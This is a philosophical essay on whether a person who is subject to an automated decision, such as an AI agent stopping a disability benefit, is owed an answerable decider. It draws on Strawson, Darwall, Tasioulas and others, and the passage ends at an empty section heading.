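# Answerability when a machine decides about a person

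## What it means to answer to someone for a decision

A person is answerable for an action when someone else is entitled to demand their reasons for it. An official is answerable in this way to a claimant, and a doctor to a patient. Philosophers of responsibility and legal theorists study the idea, and automation has made it a practical concern, because an institution can now decide about a person without any individual having weighed her case. Some philosophers argue that this can wrong her even when the decision is correct, because respect for a person requires a decision-maker whom she can question, blame or forgive.

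In an invented case, a woman has lived on a disability benefit for some years. The benefits office hands its periodic reviews to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps without approval of each one. The agent collects her medical records, compares them with the rules, classifies her as able to work and stops the payments. No official looks at the file. The woman, the affected person here, gets a letter with the outcome and wants to ask someone why.

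She may want several things from that conversation. She may want reasons. She may want to object, perhaps by pointing to a medical report that the agent never retrieved, and to have someone reconsider. If she thinks the decision was careless or callous, she may want someone to blame, then an apology, and perhaps eventually someone to forgive. One of these wishes can be met or justified without the others. If the office reconsiders, finds an error and restores the payments with arrears, she may still think that somebody owes her an apology. If the decision was right under the rules and nobody treated her badly, there is nobody to blame and nothing to forgive, but her request for reasons is just as legitimate, because it does not presuppose that anyone did wrong.

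### Resentment, forgiveness and management

Much of the modern discussion of blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson looked at how people react to one another in ordinary dealings and set aside the usual dispute over whether determinism would make punishment unjustified. If someone treads on your hand, the pain may be the same whether he was trying to help you or acting out of contempt, but your resentment will differ. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and other responses to people's good will, ill will or indifference "reactive attitudes". They rest on a demand for some degree of regard from others. Onlookers who make the same demand on someone else's behalf feel indignation, and a person who accepts that it applies to her too can feel guilt.

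Strawson said that to ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that one's action showed an attitude the other person might properly resent, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. Both require a party who had some attitude towards the woman. If the agent had none, and no official ever thought about her, it is hard to see what anyone could repudiate, except perhaps the office's indifference in leaving her case to software.

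Strawson also examined the pleas people offer against resentment. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative" is talking about a particular injury. The speaker still accepts that others can demand regard from the man, and claims only that he did not fail to show it this time. Someone who says "He's only a child" claims that such demands do not apply to the child at all. The philosopher Gary Watson later called pleas about the injury excuses and pleas about the person exemptions.

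Towards someone exempt, people tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as an object of social policy, someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may fear or pity him, and even love him in some ways, but they cannot resent him or feel grateful to him. They can talk and negotiate with him but only pretend to reason with him. The opposite is the attitude of a participant, who treats the other person as a fellow party to a relationship. Strawson admitted that this division was crude, since people sometimes take the objective view of ordinary adults too, as an aid to policy or to escape the strains of involvement. He thought that human beings cannot keep this up for long, but a benefits office can treat people this way indefinitely.

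The woman may find that she can only manage the agent, by learning which entries on a form change its output, and she may also suspect that the office is managing her.

In a 1987 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson called the reactive attitudes "incipiently forms of communication". On this view, to blame someone is to make a moral demand of them, so blame loses its point when the person lacks the moral understanding to grasp it. Philosophers call this moral address, which means speaking to someone as an agent who can understand a moral demand and respond to it, as in a complaint, an accusation or an act of forgiveness. In a 2012 book, Michael McKenna developed the idea as a conversation in stages, in which the person addressed replies, for instance with an apology.

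In *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of a book by the philosopher David Shoemaker, Talbert (2016) raises a good objection to making successful communication a condition of blame. People are angry with the dead, and with devoted torturers and Mafiosi from whom they expect no acknowledgement, and this anger does not seem misplaced. But the objection does not affect the woman's request, because she wants an answer, and dead officials cannot give her one even if she can be furious with them.

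### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a human official had stopped the woman's payments after skimming the file. The official's act shows something about her, such as carelessness or indifference to claimants. Philosophers call this attributability. Someone can also ask the official for her reasons, which is answerability. And the woman may resent what the official did, or the office may discipline the official, which is accountability. Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996. He argued that holding someone accountable exposes her to adverse treatment, and so raises questions of fairness that merely judging what her conduct reveals about her does not.

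In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory of responsibility needs all three. In his 2015 book, as Talbert describes it, he tied them to three things that people care about in one another: character, judgment and regard. Answerability goes with judgment. An answerable agent can reasonably be asked "Why did you F instead of not-F?", which requires that she was capable of seeing the case for the alternative. For the official, the alternative was to keep paying or to request a new medical report. Shoemaker thinks that a person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. It may be unfitting to criticise some adults with mild intellectual disabilities for poor moral judgment, yet fitting to demand that they feel what they have done to someone. If he is right, we cannot assume that a machine must qualify in all three senses or in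 none.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's article of the same main title, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. An agent is responsible for whatever reflects her own evaluative judgments, because others can intelligibly ask her to justify those things. Smith and Shoemaker disagree about his story of a married couple, George and Martha. In one version, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary. They are her least favourite flowers, and she keeps dropping hints until she gives up in disappointment. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the story shows two kinds of responsibility. Smith thinks George is answerable in the same way in both versions, because his conduct reflects what he judges important, though his failing is small in the first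 and grave in the second.

Antony Duff, who comes to the subject from criminal law, writes in *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018) that a person is responsible *for* something, *to* someone with the standing to call her to account, under the norms of a particular practice. Someone who fails to turn up for a drink owes her friend an answer, but she can tell a stranger that it is none of his business. Duff's *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (2024) distinguishes answerability from liability. A defendant answers to a charge, and she is liable to conviction and punishment if she cannot offer an exculpatory answer. Whoever calls her to account must in turn treat her with a certain respect, attend seriously to what she says and be ready to answer to her himself. Doing this requires at least some idea of what would count as an adequate answer.

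Smith, Shoemaker and Duff disagree partly about what has to be true before anyone must answer. Smith asks whether the demand for an answer makes sense, given where the action came from, and she allows that there may be nobody in a position to make it. Shoemaker also requires the capacity to weigh the alternative, and denies that answerability covers all of responsibility. Duff asks whether the particular person demanding an answer is entitled to do so.

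Smith's test and Duff's both matter for the woman, and she can be left without an answer under either. Perhaps nobody exercised any judgment about her. Or the people who did, such as the managers who set up the agent, may answer to auditors and ministers but recognise no duty to answer to her. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, makes this second point about AI in general. He assumes that only humans can be responsible. He argues that they need to understand the systems they use in order to know what they are doing, but that they also owe reasons to the people their decisions affect, and that this duty may be the more basic ground for demanding explanations.

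### Justification and causal explanation

It makes no sense to demand that a person justify her height, so "Why are you so short?" is at most, as Smith observes, a request for an explanation. When the woman asks why, she can be asking for an explanation, a justification, or both. A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision. For example, the agent retrieved two of the three medical reports, and a phrase in one of them tipped the classification. A justification gives the reasons that supported the decision. For example, the rules exclude anyone who can do a certain amount of work, and the evidence is that she can. An explanation may be complete and accurate and still give her no reason to accept the outcome.

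Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, distinguishes explanations from justifications, neither of which implies the other. An explanation describes what goes on in a system, while a justification appeals to standards outside it, such as the law, that people can use to judge whether the outcome is legitimate.

That independence causes trouble for anyone who has to answer on a machine's behalf. Suppose the agent stopped the benefit because it misread a badly formatted date, and an official who reads the file afterwards writes a sound justification for stopping it. The official has given the woman good reasons for the decision, but none of them played any part in it. People who ask why a decision was made normally expect reasons that both support it and led the decider to make it.

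Human deciders often fall short of this. Smith discusses research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people's justifications for their moral attitudes are often rationalisations after the fact. She replies that a quick, unreflective reaction may still embody a judgment, and she grants that no experiment has settled the matter. Either way, it would be a mistake to compare an AI agent with an imaginary official who always knows and reports her real reasons.

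### Making, endorsing, reporting and answering

In an old-fashioned office, one official might handle the whole matter. She makes the decision by weighing the case and settling it, then reports the decision to the claimant. If the claimant complains, she answers for the decision by giving her reasons and taking any criticism that follows. Her supervisor may endorse the decision after looking at the case and reaching the same view. Once an AI agent makes the decision, these roles fall to different parties and are easy to confuse.

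A call-centre worker who reads the outcome off a screen is only reporting it. A supervisor who studies the file and agrees has formed her own judgment, so on Smith's account she would be answerable for endorsing the decision. A supervisor who approves fifty outcomes in a morning without opening a file is answerable for doing that, which is different from answering for the judgment that this woman can work. A head of department who first heard of the case when the complaint arrived may meet the woman, give what reasons she can find and accept the blame. The head of department is then a stand-in, a human who answers for a machine's decision without having made it. The supervisors would also be stand-ins if they took on the same task.

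Whether a stand-in can answer for a decision depends on whether the decider itself must be answerable to the person it decides about. Someone who thinks it must will find even a well-informed stand-in inadequate, and will need to know whether a machine can answer. This view draws on Stephen Darwall's work on the authority people have to make demands of one another. Someone who thinks the person is owed a proper answer from whoever is in a position to give it can accept a stand-in in principle. The worry then is about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and, on the usual tests of control and knowledge, no human is responsible.

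Philosophers can work out through argument what a demand for reasons presupposes and whether a stand-in could meet it, but not how much people mind when nobody meets it. Statutes and court rulings are evidence of what institutions have been willing to require. Legislators also consider cost and convenience, so a legal right to a human reviewer is fairly weak evidence of a moral right to one, and the lack of a legal right is weak evidence against it.

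Experiments and surveys can show whether affected people want an explanation, a human to talk to, or just their money back. Whether their reactions are fitting is a separate question. Tollon gives the example of his own phone. He gets angry when it fails, but it is not a proper target for anger that seeks retribution. One reading of Strawson, set out by Watson, would narrow this gap between what people feel and what is fitting. On this reading, no prior fact about who is responsible underlies and explains the practice of holding people responsible. If everyone came to resent AI agents, it would then be unclear what they were getting wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that this would put any group's practices beyond criticism. That worry seems strong enough that survey results alone should not settle whether such reactions are fitting.

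Records of automated systems in use are evidence of whether the staff who took the complaints had the file in front of them, understood it, and had any power to change the outcome.

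## The argument that respect requires a decider who can be questioned

People say that everyone deserves respect, but also that some people deserve more of it than others. In his 1977 essay *Two Kinds of Respect*, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that the word covers two attitudes. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or skill, and people merit different amounts of it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something, such as a law or someone's feelings, its proper weight in deciding what to do. Everyone has an equal claim to recognition respect simply as a person, so a benefits official who thinks a claimant is lazy still owes it to her.

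That definition does not require the official to talk to the claimant. An official who gave her interests their due weight and then sent her a letter with no explanation would seem to satisfy it. Darwall later tied respect for persons to each person's authority to make demands of others, most fully in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006).

### The foot and the circle

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of getting someone to step off your foot. You might show him that you are in pain and hope for sympathy. He would have the same reason to act as anyone else who could relieve the pain, and a whimper might be enough to make him notice it. Or you might demand that he get off. The demand gives him a reason only if you have the authority to make it, either because it is your foot or because you speak as a member of a moral community whose members require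 this of one another. If he accepts the demand, he also accepts that you may complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls this kind of reason second-personal.

Darwall defines practical authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. Person A has practical authority over person B if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying. A demand is valid if it falls within that authority. B is responsible to A if A has the authority to make some such demand of B, and a second-personal reason is one that comes from a valid demand. Even questions fit this pattern, and in the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall observes that the interviewer presumes some standing to ask, and so some reason for him to answer.

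The ideas in this circle cannot be derived from ideas outside it. It would be good if the man moved his foot, but Darwall argues that no number of facts about what would be good can show that the man answers to you. Demanding that he move it does not show this either. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall's book, Korsgaard describes the speaker as attempting to give a second-personal reason. The attempt succeeds only if certain conditions hold, including that the speaker really has the authority she assumes.

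Darwall argues that everyone has some of this authority because people presuppose it when they make demands. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups outranks him, but her order differs from a bare threat only because she assumes he can see it as legitimate and hold himself to it. She would blame him for disobeying, and blame implies that he ought to be able to see the fault himself. So even when one person far outranks the other, making a demand presupposes an authority that both share.

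One of Darwall's examples helps in thinking about machines. He imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats this as the weightiest of reasons, but denies that he answers to anyone for it, even God. The man harms no one's feet, but Darwall says he respects a norm about feet without respecting the people they belong to, because he recognises no one's authority to demand anything of him. A benefits office that always decided correctly but gave claimants no standing to question its decisions would be in much the same position.

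### Three versions for machines

The philosopher of law John Tasioulas applies a related idea to judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, which considers machines that replace appeal judges outright. He judges the machines by a deliberately modest standard, under which the rule of law requires clear, public and stable rules and officials who decide in line with them. Machines ought to do well by that standard, since they do not get tired or take bribes. But he thinks these requirements exist to serve rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons and act on the result. People can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply it.

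A human judge uses the same capacity at three levels. She commits to following the law, as a set of standards that give both her and the litigants reasons to comply. She commits to making her decisions match the law, as a general policy and in each case. She also commits to this decision as the one the law requires here. Because she can make these commitments, she can take responsibility for the decision, and the litigants can hold her answerable for it. Tasioulas denies that a machine can do the same.

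Tasioulas also claims that having such a person decide one's case is valuable in itself. A litigant who loses and thinks the judge badly wrong may still value that she applied her own understanding of the law and stood behind the result. People want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Such preferences are fairly weak evidence of intrinsic value, because litigants may want a hearing only because they think it improves their chances. That explanation fits the offenders less well, since they accepted that a human might make more mistakes, but they may have been hoping for a lenient judge.

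Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*. The doctors who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and hurry on to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens studies the disease, learns from the patient, explains the treatment and waits for consent. Tasioulas sees the free doctor's practice as a model of what he calls reciprocity, in which officials and citizens guide themselves by the same standards and recognise that they both do. The picture is attractive, but the free doctor could listen and explain just as well if a colleague had made the diagnosis.

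*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), by Christine Susienka, concerns doctors, judges and others who already have duties to the particular person in front of them. Susienka argues that even if a machine reached the same conclusions as human experts, something would be missing, because recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a life-altering decision. An agent bears that weight by appreciating what the decision means for this patient or defendant, endorsing it as her own and telling him. An employee who merely reads out the system's conclusion does not bear it.

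Susienka argues that even if a machine treated people as equals by treating them all alike, this would not amount to recognition, because the defendant would not have a judge who sees him as a human being of equal worth in a vulnerable position. She thinks recognition also fails when a community spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody notices having any.

In support, she argues that a machine reasons statistically from data about other people, so the defendant gets a report about people who resemble him in a few respects, when he deserves a judgment about his own case. This argument seems to merit less weight than the rest. It applies better to a risk score built from postcodes than to an AI agent that reads the claimant's own medical records, and human doctors also reason from their earlier patients.

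Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity. A judge who passes sentence repeatedly faces the question of whether the law is good. Citizens who stop making hard decisions together may lose what the philosopher John Dewey called effective responsibility for their society. This may be a good reason for people to keep making these decisions, but it does not give the woman who lost her benefit a complaint of her own.

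Feeling the seriousness of a decision is also different from being answerable for it. A judge might agonise over a sentence and then refuse to explain it, while a brisk official might explain everything with little feeling for what is at stake.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, offer a third version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect machines to increasingly outperform human experts, so they look for a defence of human judgment that does not depend on better outcomes. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to judgment themselves, so that the two parties could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury. Unlike a machine, a juror could one day be tried herself, and she knows this when she votes to convict.

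The reversal is often only theoretical. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction, though the official who reviews disability claims could well become disabled. It is also unclear why whoever decides the individual case has to be the one exposed. If the point is that people should not impose burdens from which they are safe themselves, the ministers and managers who adopt a system could satisfy it by letting the same system decide their own claims. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also want the person judging to think "that could be me" while she is judging.

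### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the argument in quite the following form, but a composite would run like this:

1. Every person has the authority to make certain demands of others, and others respect her only if they recognise it.
2. When someone makes a serious decision about her, she may demand the reasons for it.
3. Only someone who can understand this demand, and accept that it binds them, can meet it.
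4. That someone must be whoever made the decision.
5. A machine cannot understand such a demand or accept that it is bound by one.
6. So when a machine makes a serious decision about a person, she does not get the respect that others owe her, even if the decision is correct.

We can assume for now that machines lack the capacities in question, as premise 5 says. The other premises are open to argument whatever machines turn out to be like.

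A sceptic can deny that people have any such authority. Darwall concedes that someone might accept his account of what a moral obligation is supposed to be and still deny that anyone is under one. His argument about the sergeant shows what people must assume when they make demands, and that assumption could be false. But a benefits office cannot easily take the sceptic's side, because it tells claimants that they must report changes in their health and attend assessments, and it expects them to accept these demands as legitimate. On Darwall's view, any genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it in a way that is consistent with their equal standing.

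The right to demand reasons is harder to define. Buddeberg (2013), in *Morality, the Other, and Third Persons*, defends a very broad version, on which people may ask for reasons whenever someone's actions affect them. This seems too broad if it means that someone who turns down a second date owes a justification. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, makes an exception for decisions that are properly one's own to make, such as gifts and some deeply personal choices about relationships. A disability benefit is not a gift, because it depends on whether the woman meets the conditions for it, and the office has public power over her income. Her request for reasons therefore falls well within the narrower version.

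The person being decided about may be entitled to demand only a little. Darwall allows that someone who faces a legitimate demand may not have to comply with it, but must at least take it seriously.

The third premise relies on a difference between advice and demands. You can advise a friend to take his medicine even if he will never understand why, because his reason to take it depends only on what is good for him. But you cannot sensibly hold him responsible for ignoring a demand he was unable to grasp. Whoever has to answer must therefore have what Darwall calls second-personal competence, the capacity to recognise a demand as legitimate and hold oneself to it.

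The same contrast may explain why Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, treats cancer tests and sentencing differently. When a doctor tests for cancer, people may care about little except accuracy, so a machine will do. But Tasioulas thinks that being sentenced by a robot judge would sacrifice something important even if the machine were less biased than a human judge. A diagnosis gives the patient information that bears on her own good, while a sentence holds someone responsible. A disability decision has elements of both, because it rests largely on medical findings but also settles what the public will do for the claimant and may imply that she has been exaggerating.

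The fourth step is the weak one. Darwall argues that people are accountable to one another, but it does not follow that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. None of his four definitions refers to decisions or their makers. Suppose a man's self-driving wheelchair rolls on to your foot while he is reading. You can demand that he move it, and he can recognise your authority to do so. If he refuses, he owes you an answer, even though he never decided to put the wheelchair there. The scrupulous foot-avoider goes wrong by denying that he is accountable to anyone. An office that uses a machine need not deny its accountability. It could give a member of staff the duty to hear the woman's objections and the power to act on them.

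Darwall's remarks on law also leave room for people to act on behalf of others. Someone injured by a careless driver has a personal claim to compensation, which she can press or waive, but under the rule of law she has to press it through the courts. When the state punishes, officials act in the name of the whole moral community. In both cases, someone acts for the people who make a demand, which doesn't show that someone can also act for the people who must meet it. An insurer can pay the driver's damages but cannot feel his guilt, which Darwall regards as part of holding oneself responsible.

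A defender of the premise might reply that the woman is asking for reasons, which the man in the wheelchair cannot give. He can move his wheelchair off your foot, but he had no reasons for parking it there. If the woman is entitled to the reasons that actually led to the decision, perhaps only the decider can supply them. But a judge's written reasons survive her death, and a colleague who understands them can explain them to the parties. The woman needs someone who reliably knows why the decision went as it did. That may be hard to know when the decider is a machine, but a human who did know could answer her without having made the decision.

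Support for the fourth premise must therefore come from someone other than Darwall. Susienka gives it less support than one might expect. She says that respect requires a human agent to take responsibility for *endorsing* the judgment about this person. Someone other than the judgment's maker could in principle do that, although she doubts that human sign-off on machine decisions would be enough. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do care who makes the decision, but they require a decider who could be judged in turn, and such a person need not answer questions.

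Tasioulas supports the premise most directly. He grants that people can answer for the design of a system, but thinks that deciding a particular case and standing behind the decision is quite different. If he is right, the woman has lost something of value. That conclusion is weaker than the sixth step, which is that she has not had the respect she is due. A claimant might value having a friendly official without being wronged by a surly one. To establish that the loss wronged her, Tasioulas would need to show that she had a claim to an answerable decider, as well as to a lawful decision and an honest answer.

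### Volokh's objection and the price in errors

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, disagrees with this approach. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), which Tasioulas quotes at length, he argues that "what matters is the result, not the process" and proposes a legal version of the Turing test. A panel of expert lawyers reads opinions by a machine and by human judges. If the machine's opinions persuade the panel at least as well, it may in principle replace the judges. Volokh requires the machine to give reasons that support its result, but not to explain why it reached that result. He sees the human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair, sound and efficient decisions, and he would do without them if a machine produced such decisions more reliably.

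Tasioulas replies that reasons which played no part in a decision do not assure the losing side that the law determined the result. He mentions an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow. Volokh could accept much of this, since such a classifier will fail when shown a husky in snow. Better test cases would expose the flaw, and Volokh already has a reason to want them because he is concerned with results.

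Tasioulas also argues that how a decision is made can matter apart from how good the decision is. For instance, people have reason to choose their own partners even if a wise parent would choose better. This refutes the claim that process never matters. But the example is less relevant to the woman whose benefit was stopped, because it is about running one's own life, and the decision about her benefit is not hers to make, whether an official or a machine makes it.

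Respect can also count in favour of machines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony collected cases of unwanted variation between judgments, which they call noise. In the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the system had assigned the applications at random. An applicant before the stricter judge has good grounds to feel that the system has treated her with contempt, even if she gets a patient hearing and sincere reasons. Tasioulas rightly says that some variation is legitimate, because the law often leaves a range of acceptable outcomes, but this can hardly account for so wide a gap. Sunstein adds that an algorithm treats identical cases identically. A fixed formula does, but an AI agent built on a language model may give different answers to the same file.

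Critics also complain that Tasioulas compares real machines with ideal judges, since human judges often rationalise after the fact. He responds that human judging at least makes real answerability possible, so people can hope for it. That is little comfort to a claimant whose official has never been answerable in this way. Lazar replies more practically that officials can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike, without anyone needing to know what they were thinking. But an office that uses a machine could often show these things too, so this is not a reason to prefer human deciders.

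Suppose an office has 10,000 claims to decide. A machine would get 2 per cent of them wrong, or 200, and human officials would get 5 per cent wrong, or 500. Having officials decide therefore leads to 300 more wrong decisions, about one for every 33 claimants. Some of the errors will be payments to people who do not qualify, and others will leave disabled people without an income.

In Darwall's framework, a wrongful refusal is a failure of respect as well as a loss of welfare, so the framework does not support putting respect ahead of avoiding errors. A person whom the office wrongly refuses has a valid claim to the money, and the refusal denies her something she has the authority to demand. Darwall also allows that consequences can figure within second-personal reasons. Buddeberg argues that the second-person perspective is limited, because acting responsibly requires people to consider both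 the person they are facing and the others whom their action could affect. It is easier to keep in mind a claimant sitting across the desk than the 300 people whom a different procedure would have spared.

Neither Tasioulas nor Susienka claims to know how many errors an answerable decider is worth. Tasioulas says its weight has to be settled separately for each kind of decision. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because the human courts had a record of bias against them. So their arguments can show that replacing the officials loses something that the error rates don't measure, but not that keeping it is worth 300 mistakes, or even 30.

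Giving claimants the choice would lead to fewer errors than having officials decide every case. If 1,500 of the 10,000 asked for a human decider, and their cases were typical, the officials would get 75 of those wrong and the machine would get 170 of the other 8,500 wrong. That makes 245 errors, 45 more than if the machine decided everything. Only the claimants who chose a human decider would run the higher risk of a wrongful refusal. This works only if claimants understand the error rates, and it would not satisfy someone who worries, as Susienka does, about what happens to a society that gives up making such decisions.

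The example also assumes that someone knows the error rates. Lazar discusses the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, as when a patient prefers an effective drug that nobody understands to a less effective one that doctors can explain. He answers that researchers can test the drug in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing, whereas many uses of power over people lack these features. Benefits decisions may have no agreed right answer to measure errors against. If assessors disagree about who can work, the 2 per cent figure depends on whose judgment the office used as the standard, and somebody has to answer for that choice.

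### Lotteries, fixed rules and silent juries

A lottery can be a good way of respecting people with equal claims, so respect does not always require an answerable decider. A school with more applicants than places may hold one. Nobody judges any of the children, and nobody can tell a disappointed parent why her daughter's number did not come up. The parent can still ask why the school used a lottery and whether the draw was honest, and the head teacher can answer both questions.

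Those questions must have answers. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by having a computer choose residents at random, notify them privately and keep no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither of you can show that he has the authority, and Lazar concludes that he does not have it. The problem is that nobody can check the choice, not that it was random.

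Fixed rules raise a similar problem. If a state pension begins on a person's sixty-seventh birthday, a computer can start the payments, and it would be odd to say that this disrespects anyone. People can ask legislators to defend the age limit. A supporter of answerable deciders can reply that the woman's case, unlike a lottery or an age limit, involves a judgment about the person, because the agent assessed her and classified her as able to work. This is a reasonable way to narrow the argument, but it means that the case for a human decider weakens as a benefit rule comes to resemble an age limit. An office could then meet the objection by making its rules cruder, which might well treat disabled people worse.

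Juries are a harder case for the argument, because jurors do make very serious judgments about a person, and in many countries they give no reasons. The European Court of Human Rights considered this practice in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet over the murder of the politician André Cools by answering a list of questions with "yes" or "no". The Court held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand why the jury convicted him. Precise questions and directions from the presiding judge, for example, can make this possible. Taxquet won his case because only four of the 32 questions concerned him, and they were too vague for him to know which evidence had persuaded the jury.

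So the Court accepted deciders whom the convicted person cannot question, provided that others build a procedure that makes the verdict understandable. The ruling shows what one court would accept in legal systems with a long tradition of juries, and a philosopher could still hold that silent juries are wrong. But few people who want human judges seem to think so. Tasioulas praises the jury for widening reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens take part in judging, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat it as the central example of good judgment.

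A person's claim to get an answer about a decision from somebody is separate from her claim to be judged by people like her, who share her position under the law and can feel the seriousness of what they are doing. A jury satisfies only the second claim, while an office that let a machine decide but gave the claimant a well-informed official to question would satisfy only the first. Someone who thinks that silent juries respect defendants therefore cannot object to the office on the ground that its decider does not answer questions. They would have to object that the decider is not a fellow human being, and premises about accountability do not show that it must be one.

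### Other accounts of what is missing

Some philosophers explain what is wrong with automated decisions without relying on an answerable decider. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties concern what decision-makers come to believe about a person as well as what they do. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, and the violation is then a weighty but not necessarily decisive reason against using it.

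On an account like this, the office may have wronged the woman before she asked anyone anything, because the agent never retrieved one of her medical reports and nobody could know whether it had considered her case properly. The account has an advantage over those that begin with a demand. Many claimants never complain, because they are ill or do not know that they can, and it seems wrong to say that the office owed them less. The account also applies equally to a human official who skims the file.

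Lazar turns from the individual case to political power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He argues that this power is justified only if those who hold it use it wisely, follow proper procedures and have authorisation from the people they govern. He adds that one would have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Lazar argues that the last two conditions cannot hold if nobody is able to check, so officials owe explanations mainly to the political community. They must be able to explain each decision on request, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they need not do so as they make it. Explaining the system as a whole will often be enough.

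If Lazar is right, the woman's fellow citizens may have a complaint about a secretive office even when its decision about her was correct. But his account gives her rather little as an individual. The office could explain its system fully to a parliamentary committee and still send her a letter with no explanation. Lazar does include the people affected by decisions among those owed explanations, and he thinks that someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence. Most of his argument, however, concerns what citizens need to control the powerful. In an abstract on OxTalks, an Oxford events listing, the speaker similarly suggests that broader principles of justice may often achieve what people want from a "right to a human decision" better than an individual right would.

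Some opacity may be acceptable on any of these views. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that a system which cannot explain its decisions erodes people's autonomy in principle, but denies that this always rules out using it. He reinterprets the criteria that critics use to connect explanation with dignity, arrives at a more flexible demand for transparency, and proposes three principles for regulating opaque systems. In the case of the 10,000 claims, a view like his could permit the office to use an opaque machine because it spares 300 people a wrong decision. But Lara assumes that black-box systems are the most efficient available. If a system that the office could explain made as few errors, the office would lose that justification for the opaque one.

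## Whether the machine itself can be questioned, blamed or forgiven

Suppose the woman who lost her benefit can type questions to the agent that stopped it. She asks why, and it cites the rule and two medical reports. When she mentions a third report, the agent retrieves it, changes the classification, restores her payments and says it is sorry for the distress. Agents that run on language models, which generate text, can already do all of this. So it is no longer obvious, as the argument about respect assumed, that a machine cannot understand a demand for reasons or accept that it is bound by one.

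The reconsideration is the easiest part to accept. It is useful if the new report changed the outcome because of the information in it about her health, and an office can test that without deciding whether the machine has a mind. The reasons and the apology are harder to assess.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A machine may give the woman reasons that support the decision but did not lead to it. Tasioulas raises this worry after three others about machine judges: a ruling may have no explanation, ordinary people may be unable to follow the explanation it has, and that explanation may describe correlations when they need a legal justification. He suggests that even a sound legal justification is "fool's gold" if the machine composed it afterwards and it played no part in causing the ruling.

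He mentions Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court let it decide cases and had a second program write the opinions, a company that lost because of its choice of lawyers might receive an opinion that flawlessly justified the result under patent law.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people are owed normative reasons for automated decisions, meaning reasons that count in favour of the decision. They think that people who demand the real reasons are asking for the wrong thing, because the motivating reasons that move someone to act may not justify the act. For example, a man might give blood to find out whether he has an infection because that is easier than going to his doctor. His motivating reason is a poor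 normative one, since a test at the doctor's would put nobody else at risk. On their view, someone low in the queue for a kidney should hear the moral case for the ranking, such as how much each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed. They doubt that machines should work out these normative reasons.

Their model is an American appeal court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to uncover her real motives. But they concede in a note that evidence of a bribe would matter, so appeal judges do treat real motives as relevant.

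A good justification would also not tell the woman whether the agent had read her third report. She may complain that the decision was wrong, or that nobody considered her evidence, and normative reasons address only the first complaint. If she knew the agent's real reasons, she would know what to contest, and the office could predict what the agent is likely to do with the next file. But Babic and colleagues are right that accurately explaining what produced a decision does not justify it if the reasons were bad.

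### The syntax monster

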